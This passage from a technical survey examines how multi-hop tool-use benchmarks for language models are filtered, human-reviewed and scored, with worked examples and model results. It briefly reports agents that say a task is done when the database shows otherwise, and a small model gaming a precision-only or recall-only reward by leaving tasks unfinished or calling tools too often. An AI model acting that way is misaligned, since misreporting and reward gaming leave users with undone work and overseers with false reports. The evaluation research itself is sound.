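Iskander and colleagues then ran their checks on two training sets. One was Qin and colleagues' ToolBench, and the other was ToolAlpaca, whose tools are simulated and whose questions mostly need a single call. These are the shares of items with each fault:

| Fault | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Question lacks a necessary detail | 20.4% | 17.5% |
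| Requests in the question don't belong together | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Tools can't do what the question asks | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| Arguments are missing, wrong or invented | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| Calls don't cover the whole question | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Some calls are unnecessary | 45.1% | 15.9% |
| At least one of these | 84.0% | 44.8% |

The totals come from ChatGPT's judgments, so they include its mistakes. Among the hand-marked ToolBench items, 89% of those it flagged were faulty, and it flagged 95% of the faulty ones. If those rates hold for the whole set, the true share of faulty items is about 84.0 × 0.89 / 0.95, or 79%. The same correction gives 37% for ToolAlpaca. The faults also differ in seriousness. An unnecessary call or an odd combination of requests can leave the answer correct, but an invented argument usually makes it wrong. In one ToolBench item, the user asks about the weather in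 "a specific location" and the stored call looks up San Francisco.

Iskander and colleagues trained one model on 10,000 random ToolBench items and another on 10,000 that passed all six checks. On a test set that people had cleaned, the first solved 35% of the questions and the second 52%. The two 2024 pipelines, APIGen and ToolACE, report similar gains. Adding the rejected items back into APIGen's training set lowered BFCL scores, more so for the smaller of two models. Models trained on data that passed both of ToolACE's layers did better than those trained on data that passed only the rules, even though fewer items passed both. These experiments show that the rejected items were worse on average than the accepted ones, but they don't measure how many bad items got through.

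Later pipelines have changed the judge's task. *LoopTool* (2025) shows the judge two different sets of calls for the same conversation and asks it to assess both for correctness, choice of function, arguments and completeness. The prompt also states when the conversation took place, so that the judge can check requests with relative dates such as "tomorrow". Finding the difference between two answers is probably easier than judging one alone, but comparing them does not reveal a mistake that both contain.

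Other recent pipelines try to prevent faults while building the items. *ToolWeave* chooses the tools, goal and detailed plan before it writes any dialogue, and Lu and colleagues' Firefly writes the question only after the calls have run. This reduces the risk of faulty calls and leaves most of the remaining risk in the wording. ToolWeave's last step varies the language and adds controlled noise. Any check of the wording should come after that step, because a paraphrase can drop a detail that a call needs.

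### How many bad items a judge leaves behind

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items, of which 200 are bad, and a judge rejects 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. That leaves 40 bad items and 720 good ones, so 5.3% of the kept items are bad. In general, if a share b of the items is bad, and the judge rejects a share s of the bad ones and a share f of the good ones, the share of bad items left is

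b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

| Filter | Bad items kept | Good items kept | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20.0% |
| Judge that rejects 80% of bad items | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Judge that rejects 40% of bad items | 120 | 720 | 14.3% |
| Two 80% judges with unrelated mistakes | 8 | 648 | 1.2% |
| Two 80% judges, where the second misses all that the first missed | 40 | 648 | 5.8% |

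The third row can describe a judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose half of the 200 bad items contain mistakes that any model from the same family would make, such as a false birth date that they all learned. A judge from that family accepts all 100 of these and rejects 80% of the others, so it rejects 40% of the bad items overall. Of the 120 bad items that remain, 100 contain shared mistakes. A model from that family would therefore give the same wrong answer as the reference on 83% of the remaining bad items, up from 50% before filtering. The judge reduces the number of bad items, but a larger share of those that remain favour its own family.

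The result in the last row is worse than with the first judge alone, because the second judge finds no more bad items but still discards 10% of the good ones, which raises the share of bad items among those kept. A second judge helps only if the two tend to make different mistakes, which is a reason to use models from different companies or to replace one of the models with a program.

A judge's rejection rate doesn't show how good the judge is. The 80% judge rejects 240 items and the 40% judge rejects 160, so the weaker judge makes the data look cleaner. In APIGen, the judge rejected only 6% of the DeepSeek-V2 items it saw, perhaps because few were bad or perhaps because it couldn't detect their faults. To find out which, a team needs people to check a sample of the accepted items. It can also plant known faults, such as a birth date that is one day off, and count how many the judge finds.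 Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the result is best read as an upper limit on the share of natural faults the judge would find.

### Keeping the items that several solvers agree on

Another automatic check is to give the question to models that haven't seen the reference answer. If several of them independently reach that answer, it is probably right and the question is probably clear. If they agree on a different one, the reference answer should be rechecked. This works best for calculations, because on factual questions several models may have learned the same wrong fact.

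The check is also biased towards easy items. Suppose a pipeline has 800 good items, 500 easy and 300 hard, and a model solves 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. If the pipeline keeps only the items this model solves, 475 easy and 120 hard items remain, and the hard share falls from 37.5% to 20%. The model scores 100% on the resulting test, while a second model of the same ability, whose mistakes fall on different items, scores about 84%. Both would have scored 74% on the original 800. The filter raises both models' scores and creates a 16-point gap between two equally good models.

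With more solvers, the effect depends on the rule. This is what happens with five solvers whose mistakes are independent:

| An item stays if | Easy items (each solver right 95% of the time) | Hard items (40%) | Hardest items (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one solver is right | 100% | 92% | 23% |
| at least three are right | 99.9% | 32% | 0.1% |
| all five are right | 77% | 1% | 0% |

Even the mildest rule removes most of the hardest items, which are the ones that would distinguish the next generation of models. In practice that rule would remove even more of them, because real models tend to fail on the same items.

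Trivedi and colleagues used the mild rule when they built MuSiQue. They dropped every single-hop question for which none of five trained models gave an answer that shared any words with the reference. They did this because errors build up along a chain and marking a large collection by hand would have taken too long. Some of the dropped questions must have been correct but difficult. ToolACE uses a weaker form of agreement, in which the same model generates each assistant action several times and the pipeline keeps only consistent decisions. This removes random slips but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

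Disagreement between models and the reference answer is better used to choose which items people should check. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 485 questions from Scale AI. After people had reviewed every item, the team ran four strong models of the time and picked out the items where all four answers differed from the reference. They put these items through the refinement process again instead of deleting them, so hard items could stay and wrong references could be corrected.

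This leaves a smaller bias. A wrong reference that matched one of the four models' answers didn't get the extra review. The four models had failed every reviewed item, so corrections could only raise their scores, while another model that had matched a faulty reference would lose a point. Even so, o1-preview, which wasn't one of the four, had the best score in the paper, 61.83%.

### Testing whether the steps depend on each other

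An item can pass all of these checks and still not be a multi-hop question. HotpotQA, one of the datasets behind MoreHopQA, has a question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A model is meant to identify the author, Kurt Vonnegut, and then find the novel. But the passages supplied with the question mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can skip the first step.

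Trivedi and colleagues explain why such shortcuts matter. If a model gets each of k steps right with probability p, but can answer the last step by itself with probability r greater than pᵏ, it does better by skipping the earlier steps. With p = 0.9 and four steps, any r above 0.66 is enough.

Their test removes the earlier answer from the later question. For every arrow from sub-question qⱼ to sub-question qᵢ, a strong model M has to fail when the answer aⱼ is masked:

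M(qᵢ without aⱼ) ≠ aᵢ

If the model M still finds the answer aᵢ when the earlier answer is masked in the sub-question, the sub-question doesn't really depend on that earlier answer. A second condition requires that M can't answer a sub-question without the supporting passages, which is the reading-test equivalent of the no-tools score. Only 26.5% of the later-hop questions passed the filter. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated it on the finished validation questions with newly trained models, 79.0% passed. The other 21% failed because the result depends partly on which model does the testing, and a stronger model will usually find more shortcuts.

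The Akroyd Stuart question has two dependencies to test. With the name masked, the second sub-question becomes "When was [someone] born?", which nobody can answer from the question alone. With the date masked, the third becomes "Which day of the week was [some date]?" A model will guess the correct answer, Thursday, about one time in seven, so one correct answer doesn't prove that it used a shortcut. A better test is to mask the dates in many such items and check whether the model does clearly better than 14%.

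When a question uses tools, its masked version should go to the tool as well as to the model. A birth-date tool that ignores its arguments, as ToolHop's inventor_lookup may do, would return 28 January 1864 even for the name "unknown". A model could then get the date without the first lookup, even though the item shows the second sub-question as depending on the first.

Masking sub-questions also misses a leak that appears when the generator merges them and names the inventor in the final wording. To catch this, a team can remove the first tool and check whether a model still solves the whole question. Trivedi and colleagues did something similar for reading tests by pairing each question with a copy whose passages lacked the answer to one step. A model that answered the copy anyway must have used a shortcut or its memory.

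Parallel parts need the opposite test, in which changing one sub-answer should leave the other unchanged. Suppose the first lookup in the Diesel question returned a different inventor in place of Akroyd Stuart. The date of birth and weekday would change, and the final yes or no might too, but the calls about Diesel should keep the same arguments and results. Now suppose a generator had rewritten the question to ask about the engine that Maschinenfabrik Augsburg tested 33 years after Akroyd Stuart's birth. The year is still 1897 and the answer is the same, but a different birth date would now lead to a different year and perhaps to no engine. The item would look parallel, but a model that sent both lookups at once would have to guess the year.

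A checker can test whether calls are dependent or parallel by changing the result of one call, rerunning the reference calls, and noting which others change. These should be exactly the calls that come after it in the dependency graph. The new result must be one that would affect a dependent call. For example, moving a birth date by exactly a week leaves the weekday unchanged, which would make a real dependency look false. For tools that alter something, such as a calendar, it also helps to run the parallel calls in both orders, because one call can book the slot that the other needs.

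### Human review

People can catch faults that automatic checks miss, such as a question nobody would ask, but they are expensive and disagree with one another. Teams have had people rate a sample of items, repair a finished test, or write items with a model.

In VAKRA's human study, 87% of the multi-hop and 96% of the multi-source questions counted as high quality. Naik and colleagues drew the 60 questions for each setting evenly from 12 clusters of domains. Three annotators scored every question from 1 to 4 on four general criteria, and on two more if it used documents. A question needed an average above 3 to count as high quality.

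That threshold is lenient. A question with three scores of 4 and a score of 1 for leaking the answer averages 3.25 and passes, although a leak can remove the need for the second hop. The sample is also small. If 52 of the 60 multi-hop questions passed, the true pass rate could be from about 76% to 93%. The sample doesn't represent the test exactly either, because every cluster contributed five questions regardless of its size.

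The annotators gave identical scores 77% of the time in the first setting and 90% in the second. But most questions received top marks, and people who all give high scores often agree even when they pay no attention. Two annotators who each gave full marks to a random 95% of items would agree on 90.5% of them. The usual statistic for correcting this is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the multi-source questions, kappa was between −0.05 and −0.02 for the four general criteria and about 0.87 for the two that concern documents. On the multi-hop questions, the highest value was 0.33. So the annotators agreed that most items were good but hardly agreed on which were bad. The study supports a high average quality, but a team couldn't use these ratings to decide which items to remove.

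ToolBench's test set had 1,100 questions that language models had written and nobody had checked by hand. Iskander and colleagues had five annotators examine 674 of them, and found that 27.6% lacked necessary details, 21.5% combined unrelated requests, and 32.7% asked for something the available tools couldn't do. The annotators rewrote the questions they could fix quickly. For example, one question about a family film night also asked for the latest versions of three programming languages for a cousin. They turned it into a request from somebody learning to program, who wants a video about C++, a download of the video and the same version numbers. They discarded 254 questions (37.7%) with more serious errors, which left 420.

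Models that had already taken the original test had therefore been given many questions that no model could answer properly. Their scores would have been too low, unless the marking gave credit for recognising an impossible request. The annotators' verdicts were also open to dispute. On a trial batch of 20 training items, they agreed least on solvability, the most important criterion for a test, with a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.51 for unrelated requests and 0.67 for missing details.

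The ToolComp team wrote example questions by hand, had a model generate more, and filtered the results. They added the rejected questions to the prompt as examples of what to avoid and had the model try again. People then refined and validated the remaining questions. Each question had to require a chain of dependent calls and have a final answer that a program could verify.

For the reference answers, a model called FireFunction-V1 first proposed a plan, which an annotator checked and could modify. The model then worked through the question one step at a time, using the same tools as the annotator. The annotator marked the reasoning, choice of tool and input of every step as correct or incorrect, and rewrote whatever was wrong before the model continued, which kept early mistakes from affecting later steps. This process also produced 1,731 step labels. Afterwards, the authors and three trusted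 annotators reviewed every item again.

This is a slow way to produce 485 questions, and an annotator who starts from a model's plan is likely to accept a reasonable plan even if a shorter one exists. ToolComp counts a step as correct if it is a reasonable action towards the answer, so the stored calls show one good route, and other reasonable routes should also earn credit.

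## Scoring a model's calls and final answer

Once an item has passed its checks, a program or a judge has to decide whether a model got it right. For the question about whether Akroyd Stuart and Diesel were born on the same weekday, the marker can look at the calls as the model wrote them, the results those calls return, or the final yes or no. These methods can disagree about the same trajectory:

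| What the model does | Calls match in the stored order | Calls match in any valid order | Results match when re-run | Final answer matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the six reference calls, Akroyd Stuart's first, and answers yes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Makes the same calls, Diesel's first, and answers yes | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Shortens a company's name in a way the tool accepts, and answers yes | fail | fail | pass | pass |
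| Makes no calls and guesses yes | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Makes the six reference calls and answers no | pass | pass | pass | fail |

If a tool changes something, such as a booking, the marker can also inspect the database afterwards. That wouldn't help here, because looking up birthdays doesn't change the database.

### Matching the written calls

The single-turn part of BFCL compares the model's call with a stored one without running it. A program parses the call into a function name and arguments. The name must match, every required argument must be present, and each value must have the right type and appear on a list of accepted values. The program ignores capitalization, spaces and some punctuation in text values. This method needs no working tools, but the list must include every reasonable wording. If the list contains only "Richard Hornsby & Sons", a model that writes "Hornsby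 & Sons" fails.

RoTBench, a robustness test that Ye and colleagues used in their August 2025 paper, has stricter rules. It checks whether the model chose the right tool, then whether it filled in exactly the reference set of parameters, then whether the values are correct. Averaged over five levels of noise, GPT-4o chose the right tool in 78.76% of cases, had both the right tool and the right parameters in 49.43%, and had everything right in 31.52%. A model fails the second check if it adds a harmless optional argument, so some of the drop from 78.76% to 49.43% may not reflect real mistakes.

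The marker has to compare parallel calls as a set. In BFCL's item about Taylor Swift and Maroon 5, neither call needs the other's result, so BFCL accepts them in either order. Five parallel calls can come in 120 orders, and requiring a fixed one would fail some models for a choice that makes no difference. In a chain, order matters, so the marker has to check that each result arrived before the call that needs it. If a round can hold two calls, the Diesel question has 63 valid schedules, and only one of them finishes in three rounds.

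A marker has to record the round of each call as well as its position in the list. When Qwen2.5-32B answered the Operation Lighthouse question, it wrote the two lookups before the calculations, which is the right order, but it sent them all in one batch with invented inputs. Checking only the position of each call would miss this error.

ToolHop's count of call errors also misses invented values, because Ye and colleagues count only calls to tools that don't exist, parameters that don't exist and missing required parameters. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, which made parallel calls on most of ToolHop's chains, had call errors in only 15.78% and 12.46% of the questions. The 72-billion model, which rarely made parallel calls, had errors in 13.27%, and its greater accuracy showed only in its final answers.

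Ye and colleagues also ran the models with ReAct, a format in which a model writes out its reasoning before each call. With tool use optional, the 14-billion model rose from 26.13% to 46.13% and the 32-billion model from 22.61% to 48.04%. These gains suggest that both models could do much more of the task than their first scores implied, and that calling too early was a large part of the problem. But ReAct changes more than the timing of calls, and its effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 12.76% to 57.79%, the highest score in the comparison, while Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 32.76% to 4.82%. Each score therefore reflects the model and the interface together.

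### Matching the final answer

ToolHop's accuracy depends only on the final answer. Ye and colleagues give one point if the stored answer is "in" the model's output and none otherwise. This works for an answer like "Herbert Akroyd Stuart", which is unlikely to appear by chance.

The published rule can mark a wrong answer correct when the expected answer is very short. The answer to the *Little Joe* question is "r", for Rudolf. In one printed run, a tool returned only "Error." and GPT-4o gave "error" as its final answer. Ye and colleagues present this as a failure, but "error" contains an r, so the rule as written would mark it correct. GPT-4o also put its answer between tags containing the word "answer", which has an r too. If the rule applied to the whole output, every reply to this question in the right format would pass. The actual scoring program may be stricter than the published rule.

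Numbers have the same problem, since a reply of 15 contains the stored answer 5. "Thursday or Friday" contains Thursday, and "I don't know" contains "no". The rule can also reject correct answers, such as 28/01/1864 when the stored answer is "28 January 1864". A safer program extracts the answer from its tags, converts dates and numbers to a standard form, and compares the whole answer. An LLM judge handles free wording better but makes its own mistakes.

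Even with perfect marking, the score depends on what the tools return after a mistake. Ye and colleagues took the questions in which a GPT model had made a faulty call and ran them again with a bare message, such as "Failed!", in place of the detailed one. The counts below follow from their percentages:

| Model | Questions with a faulty call | Correct with detailed messages | Correct with a bare message |
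|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 117 | 43 (36.75%) | 25 (21.37%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 109 | 42 (38.53%) | 13 (11.93%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 116 | 34 (29.31%) | 14 (12.07%) |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 45 (47.87%) | 23 (24.47%) |

One of the published tables probably swaps the labels of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo, because the error rates reported elsewhere in the paper imply 116 and 109 questions instead. Accuracy fell by 20.66 percentage points on average. Across the four models, 100 correct answers became wrong and 11 wrong ones became correct. The effect is large on these questions but modest on the whole test, where GPT-4o lost 22 answers out of 995, or about two points.

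### Credit for each sub-question

A final answer can't distinguish a model that solved five of six sub-questions from one that solved none. For their August 2025 test set, Ye and colleagues therefore give partial credit. If an item has n sub-questions, and the model makes p calls and solves q of the sub-questions, then

Solve-P = q/p (precision)

Solve-R = q/n (recall)

Solve-F1 = 2 · Solve-P · Solve-R / (Solve-P + Solve-R)

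When the model solves at least one sub-question, the last formula simplifies to 2q/(p + n).

Suppose a model works on the Diesel question, so n = 6:

1. It looks up both inventors and gets both names.
2. It asks for both birth dates. Akroyd Stuart's arrives, but Diesel's call lacks a required argument and fails.
3. It gets the weekday for Akroyd Stuart and, on the second attempt, Diesel's birth date.
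4. It asks for the weekday of Diesel's birth date twice, both times in a format that the tool rejects.
5. It works out the weekday itself and answers yes.

The trajectory makes eight calls and solves five sub-questions. Solve-P is 5/8 = 62.5%, Solve-R is 5/6 = 83.3%, and Solve-F1 is 10/14 = 71.4%. Scoring only the final answer would give this trajectory full credit.

The formulas don't include the order of calls, so a model that remembers both names and dates could send all six calls in one batch and score 100% on all three measures. Both weekday calls in the example return "Thursday", so if the program only looks for stored answers in the results, a model that asks about Akroyd Stuart's weekday twice could also get credit for Diesel's.

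Scoring a model on precision or recall alone encourages bad behavior. When Ye and colleagues trained a small model with a reward for precision only, it left tasks unfinished. When they rewarded only solved sub-questions, it called tools too often. F1 is a sensible compromise because it combines precision and recall.

### When a model makes no calls

If a model makes no calls, q/p would divide by zero, so Ye and colleagues set Solve-P to 1. One can defend this on the grounds that none of the model's calls was wrong, but it also gives perfect precision to a model that does nothing, though its recall and F1 are zero.

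This could explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest precision of any model in the comparison (52.78%) but the lowest F1 (23.24%), with a recall of 23.13%. For the single-hop items, we can work out from the published averages how many had no calls. A recall of 20% means that Flash solved 10 of the 50 items. Those ten could add at most 10 to the sum of the precision scores, but an average precision of 37% over 50 items gives a sum of 18.5. That sum and the average F1 of 18% are possible only if Flash made no calls on exactly ten items and made two calls on three of the ten it solved. On the 40 items where it did make calls, its precision was about 21%.

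For the other three shapes, the averages give only an upper limit on the number of items without calls. Recall and F1 together imply a minimum precision for the items with calls, and items without calls could account for the rest of the reported precision. At most 5 parallel single-hop questions, 24 multi-hop questions and 17 parallel multi-hop questions could have had no calls. Flash therefore made no calls on between 10 and 56 of the test's 200 items, and the rule added between 5 and 28 points to its precision. The gap between precision and recall is about 30 points, so the rule could explain nearly all of it. The true figure may be well below the limit, though, because a model that makes one correct call and then stops also has high precision and low recall. It would be clearer to report the share of items without calls separately and average precision over the rest.

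### Scores by shape of question

These are the Solve-F1 scores of some of the models for each shape, in per cent:

| Model | Single-hop | Parallel single-hop | Multi-hop | Parallel multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.73 | 35.75 | 45.09 | 62.77 |
| GPT-4o | 19.47 | 30.48 | 31.48 | 52.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.67 | 32.81 | 20.75 | 38.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.00 | 30.50 | 16.89 | 27.59 |
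| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 33.31 | 30.09 | 35.95 | 46.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 33.29 | 28.69 | 10.56 | 21.37 |
| The same Qwen3-8B after training on the pipeline's questions | 45.00 | 39.31 | 53.61 | 60.24 |

Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on single-hop questions and best on parallel multi-hop ones, although the labels suggest that single-hop questions should be the easiest. Of the 15 set-ups that Ye and colleagues tested without extra training, 13 also scored higher on parallel multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones. The cause is therefore more likely to be in the questions or the metric than in Claude.

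Part of the rise in F1 comes from how the metric is calculated. A model that fails once but eventually gets every call right has an F1 of 2/3 on a single-hop question and 16/17, or 94%, on a question with eight sub-questions. But recall ignores failed attempts, and Claude's recall also rose, from 36.00% to 79.24%. Partial credit doesn't explain that rise either, because if every sub-question were equally hard, average recall would be the same for short and long questions, and lower for chains, where a failure blocks the later steps.

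So the sub-questions in single-hop items, or their tools, were probably harder to get right than those in longer questions. One possible reason is that spare tools make up a much larger share of the list in single-hop items. Strict tools may matter too. If a tool accepts only one way of writing a name, a model that doesn't find it fails the whole single-hop item. In a longer question, the model often calls the same tool several times and can reuse a format that worked. Longer questions may also contain more calculations, which a model can get right without guessing how a tool stores its facts. To check, a team could split the long questions into their sub-questions and run each one as a single-hop item with the same tools.

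There are 50 items per shape, so each single-hop item counts for two points of recall. Claude's 36% recall is 18 items out of 50, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 50%. Claude's 36-point gap in F1 between single-hop and parallel multi-hop questions is too large to be chance, but the 9-point gap between single-hop and parallel single-hop questions could be. All 50 single-hop items also come from one pipeline, so a fault in how it builds single-hop tools would affect every model.

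### Comparing whole trajectories

For TRAJECT-Bench, He and colleagues report several measures side by side. Exact match requires the model to call exactly the reference tools, whatever their arguments. Inclusion is the share of reference tools that the model called, and usage checks the arguments. One LLM judge rates how well the trajectory could solve the request, apparently out of ten, and another decides whether the final answer is correct. These are some of the results, in per cent:

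| Model | Parallel, easy wording: exact match / final answer | Parallel, hard wording | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 84.6 / 90.5 | 44.5 / 51.7 | 81.9 / 81.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1 / 91.1 | 44.2 / 49.8 | 80.7 / 84.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5 / 90.2 | 32.1 / 44.8 | 82.1 / 83.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7 / 83.4 | 15.5 / 38.0 | 69.3 / 67.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 67.6 / 71.4 | 13.5 / 24.6 | 58.3 / 57.3 |

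Dependencies between calls add difficulty for most models, as He and colleagues conclude, but indirect wording adds far more. Claude 4's exact-match score fell 40 points when the request became indirect and less than 3 when the calls became dependent. Kimi K2 did slightly better on the sequential questions than on the easy parallel ones. Every model got worse as trajectories grew longer, most steeply between three and five tools.

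Exact match penalizes a wrong tool and an unnecessary call equally. Models confused similar tools, such as music searches on Spotify and YouTube Music. When asked about an airport in Zurich, a model also requested the codes of every airport in the world, which wastes tokens but doesn't make the answer wrong. Inclusion, the share of required tools that a model called, is more lenient. On the hard parallel questions, Claude 3.7 called 55.4% of the required tools, but it called exactly the right ones on only 13.5% of the questions.

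Models also got final answers right without the reference tools. GPT-5 mini must have done this on at least 22.5% of the hard parallel questions, the difference between its two scores. In another experiment, a search program picked 20 tools for each question. On hard questions it found only about 58% of the tools needed, and Claude 4's exact match fell to 3.1%, yet the judge still accepted 26.4% of Claude's final answers. The scores alone don't show whether Claude found other valid routes, answered from memory, or had a lenient judge.

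The judge's ratings of whole trajectories followed exact match closely. Claude 4 got 8.549 on the easy parallel questions and 4.882 on the hard ones. He et al. take this agreement as a sign that the judge can replace exact match when no reference exists. But if valid alternatives were common, a judge that recognised them should give clearly higher ratings than exact match, so either they were rare or the judge missed them. Claude 4, the default judge, was also one of the models tested.

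### Re-running the calls

VAKRA's marking avoids the problem of alternative routes by comparing results instead of calls. Naik and colleagues mark each trajectory in up to three stages, and a failure at one stage ends the process:

1. A program re-runs the model's calls and checks whether the results contain everything that the reference calls return. An LLM judge decides unclear cases, such as partial matches and differences in format.
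2. The judge checks that the final answer is based on the tools' results and agrees with the reference answer.
3. If the item has rules about which sources the model may use, a program checks that the model followed them.

Re-running the calls works because VAKRA's databases are frozen, so a call returns the same result each time. The first stage checks only whether the necessary information is there, so a model that calls every tool it can find would pass. Comparing results as a set can also hide a missing call. The six calls in the Diesel question return only five different values, because "Thursday" appears twice, so the comparison wouldn't detect that the model had skipped one of the two calls that return "Thursday".

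GPT-5.5 did best, with 70.4% on single calls to specific endpoints and 52.4% on multi-hop questions. It scored 50–51% on questions that require combining general tools and 26.0% on those that combine databases with documents. On the single-call questions, it chose the right tool in 92.8% of cases, also had the right argument names in 92.6% and the right values in 81.8%, and went on to give a correct final answer in 70.4%. Choosing the tool was a smaller problem than filling in values or reading the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost more between the call and the answer, making the right call in 76.3% of cases but answering correctly in 49.5%.

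The drop on multi-hop questions may look like evidence that models struggle with dependencies, but some drop is inevitable when a question needs two calls instead of one. If the second call were no harder than the first, the expected score would be the single-call score multiplied by the chance of getting one more call right:

| Model | Single-call score | Chance of a correct call | Expected with two calls | Actual multi-hop score |
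|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.4% | 81.8% | 57.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.3% | 81.8% | 49.3% | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.5% | 76.3% | 37.8% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 47.5% | 73.3% | 34.8% | 32.7% |

For Claude and GLM-5.1, two dependent calls seem about as hard as two separate calls. Gemini scored 12 points lower than expected, so the dependency probably lowered its score. The estimate is rough because the two sets contain different questions. Naik and colleagues also report that every model except GPT-5.5 lost more than half its accuracy as chains grew longer, but few of their questions have more than two hops.

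The lowest scores came from questions that the rules on sources made unanswerable. If there were 82 such questions, which fits the published percentages, GPT-5.5 got four right, Claude Opus 4.7 got two, and the best model got 14. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude is too small to show which is better, but all the models did badly. The judge in the first two stages was GPT-OSS-120B, which was also one of the models tested, so its own score calls for some caution.

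### Inspecting what the calls changed

For tasks that change records, the best evidence of success is the records themselves. BFCL's multi-turn part runs the model's calls and compares the resulting state with the expected one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) goes further with ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test environment whose benchmark contains 507 business tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. Kundu (2026) announced its release through Hugging Face in October, in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*.

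Microsoft gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The task starts with an empty list of special requests and an open support ticket, and it defines the correct final state of both. An agent fails if it says the request is done but leaves the list empty. Without this check, the guest would discover the mistake at check-in.

For every attempt, the program resets the database, and another part of the system plays the user, who reveals some details only when the model asks for them. At the end, the program runs the task's m checks. Each check cᵢ gives 1 or 0, and the verdict V is their product:

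V = c₁ · c₂ · … · c_m

The model therefore fails the task if any check fails. It can reach the right state by any route, but missing, wrong or extra changes, such as a refund to the wrong customer, fail the checks. *Agent-Diff* (2026) uses a similar method for business software. It compares the whole state before and after the run, so it can also detect changes to unrelated records.

The final state doesn't record everything a model did. A model that cancels a booking and only then asks the user to confirm leaves the same database as one that asks first. ThinkingBox keeps a log of events for checks that need it, and in 30 tasks it also grades the final message, for example on whether it includes details the model has to disclose. Benchmarks of lookup questions, such as ToolHop, have no final state to inspect.

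Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times with each of 18 models, which makes 10,140 runs per model. They report the average success rate of a single run (pass@1), the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 runs (pass@20) and the share solved all 20 times (pass^20):

| Model | Single run | At least once in 20 | All 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | not listed here | 47.53% |
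| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | not listed here | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% |

Claude Opus 5 solved nearly half of the tasks 20 times in a row, so most of its success came from tasks that it solves reliably. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would almost never solve one 20 times in a row (0.665²⁰ is about 0.03%). Qwen3.8-27B was much less consistent, succeeding in some runs and failing in others on about 78% of the tasks. A single run of one of those tasks could have given either result.

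## Questions that models can answer without the tools

A model can answer the Akroyd Stuart question correctly without using anything a tool returns. It may remember who developed the engine and when he was born, and then work out the weekday itself. A grader that checks only the final answer will mark this correct. Checking the tool calls too helps a little, but a model can make the right calls and still answer from memory.

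There are several ways to get an item right without the skill it is supposed to test:

| Route | How it would work on the Akroyd Stuart question | Would a run without tools reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the facts | It remembers the inventor and his birth date from an encyclopedia | Yes |
| It has seen the benchmark | Its training text included the question and the answer "Thursday" | Yes |
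| It trained on the same pipeline | It has practised on many tools that GPT-4o wrote in the same style | No |
| It finds the answer during the test | A web search returns a copy of the test set | No |
| The wording gives a step away | The question names the inventor, or a tool has the name akroyd_stuart_birth_date | Only if the leak is in the question |
| The answer is easy to guess | One guess in seven gets the weekday right | Yes |

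A model's score can be corrected for guessing. If the model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance g of being right, its score is s = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (s − g)/(1 − g). A model that scores 70% on yes-or-no questions, where g is 1/2, knows 40% of the answers. With the same score on questions whose answer is a day of the week, where g is 1/7, it knows 65%.

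A lucky guess isn't contamination, because the model hasn't seen the question or its answer before. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by which remedies fail against it. Contamination is direct if the training data include the test items, and derivative if they include only the source text, such as an article about Akroyd Stuart. It is temporal if they include the outcome of an event the model is supposed to predict. It is distributional if the items are new but follow a pattern the model was trained on, and acquired if it happens during the test. A private test set prevents only direct contamination.

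These categories are hard to apply consistently. When two outside coders recorded how published evaluations handle such problems, their agreement (kappa) on individual variables ranged from 0.00 to 0.35.

### ToolHop with and without its tools

In August 2025, Ye and colleagues ran ToolHop in three settings: with no tools, with tools that the model had to use, and with tools that it could use or ignore. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

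| Model | No tools | Tools required | Tools optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.99 | 44.32 | 45.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 13.77 | 47.54 | 44.72 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 38.89 | 55.58 | 55.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.48 | 49.35 | 57.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.07 | 38.99 | 42.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.55 | 35.18 | 33.37 |

GPT-4o gained 25 points from having to use the tools. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 15.

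GPT-4o answered 189 of the 995 questions correctly without tools and 441 with them, so it got at least 252 right only with tools. Claude answered 552 correctly without tools and 491 with them, so it could have got anywhere from 0 to 443 right only with tools. A score between 40% and 50% is therefore good evidence of tool use for GPT-4o but very weak evidence for Claude, unless someone compares its two runs question by question.

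The summary score makes this problem worse. In their main results, Ye and colleagues give each model a single ToolHop score, the average of the three settings, so the run without tools counts for a third of it. On this score Gemini 2.5 Pro (45.32%) is nine points ahead of GPT-4o (36.31%), although GPT-4o was five points ahead when both had to use the tools.

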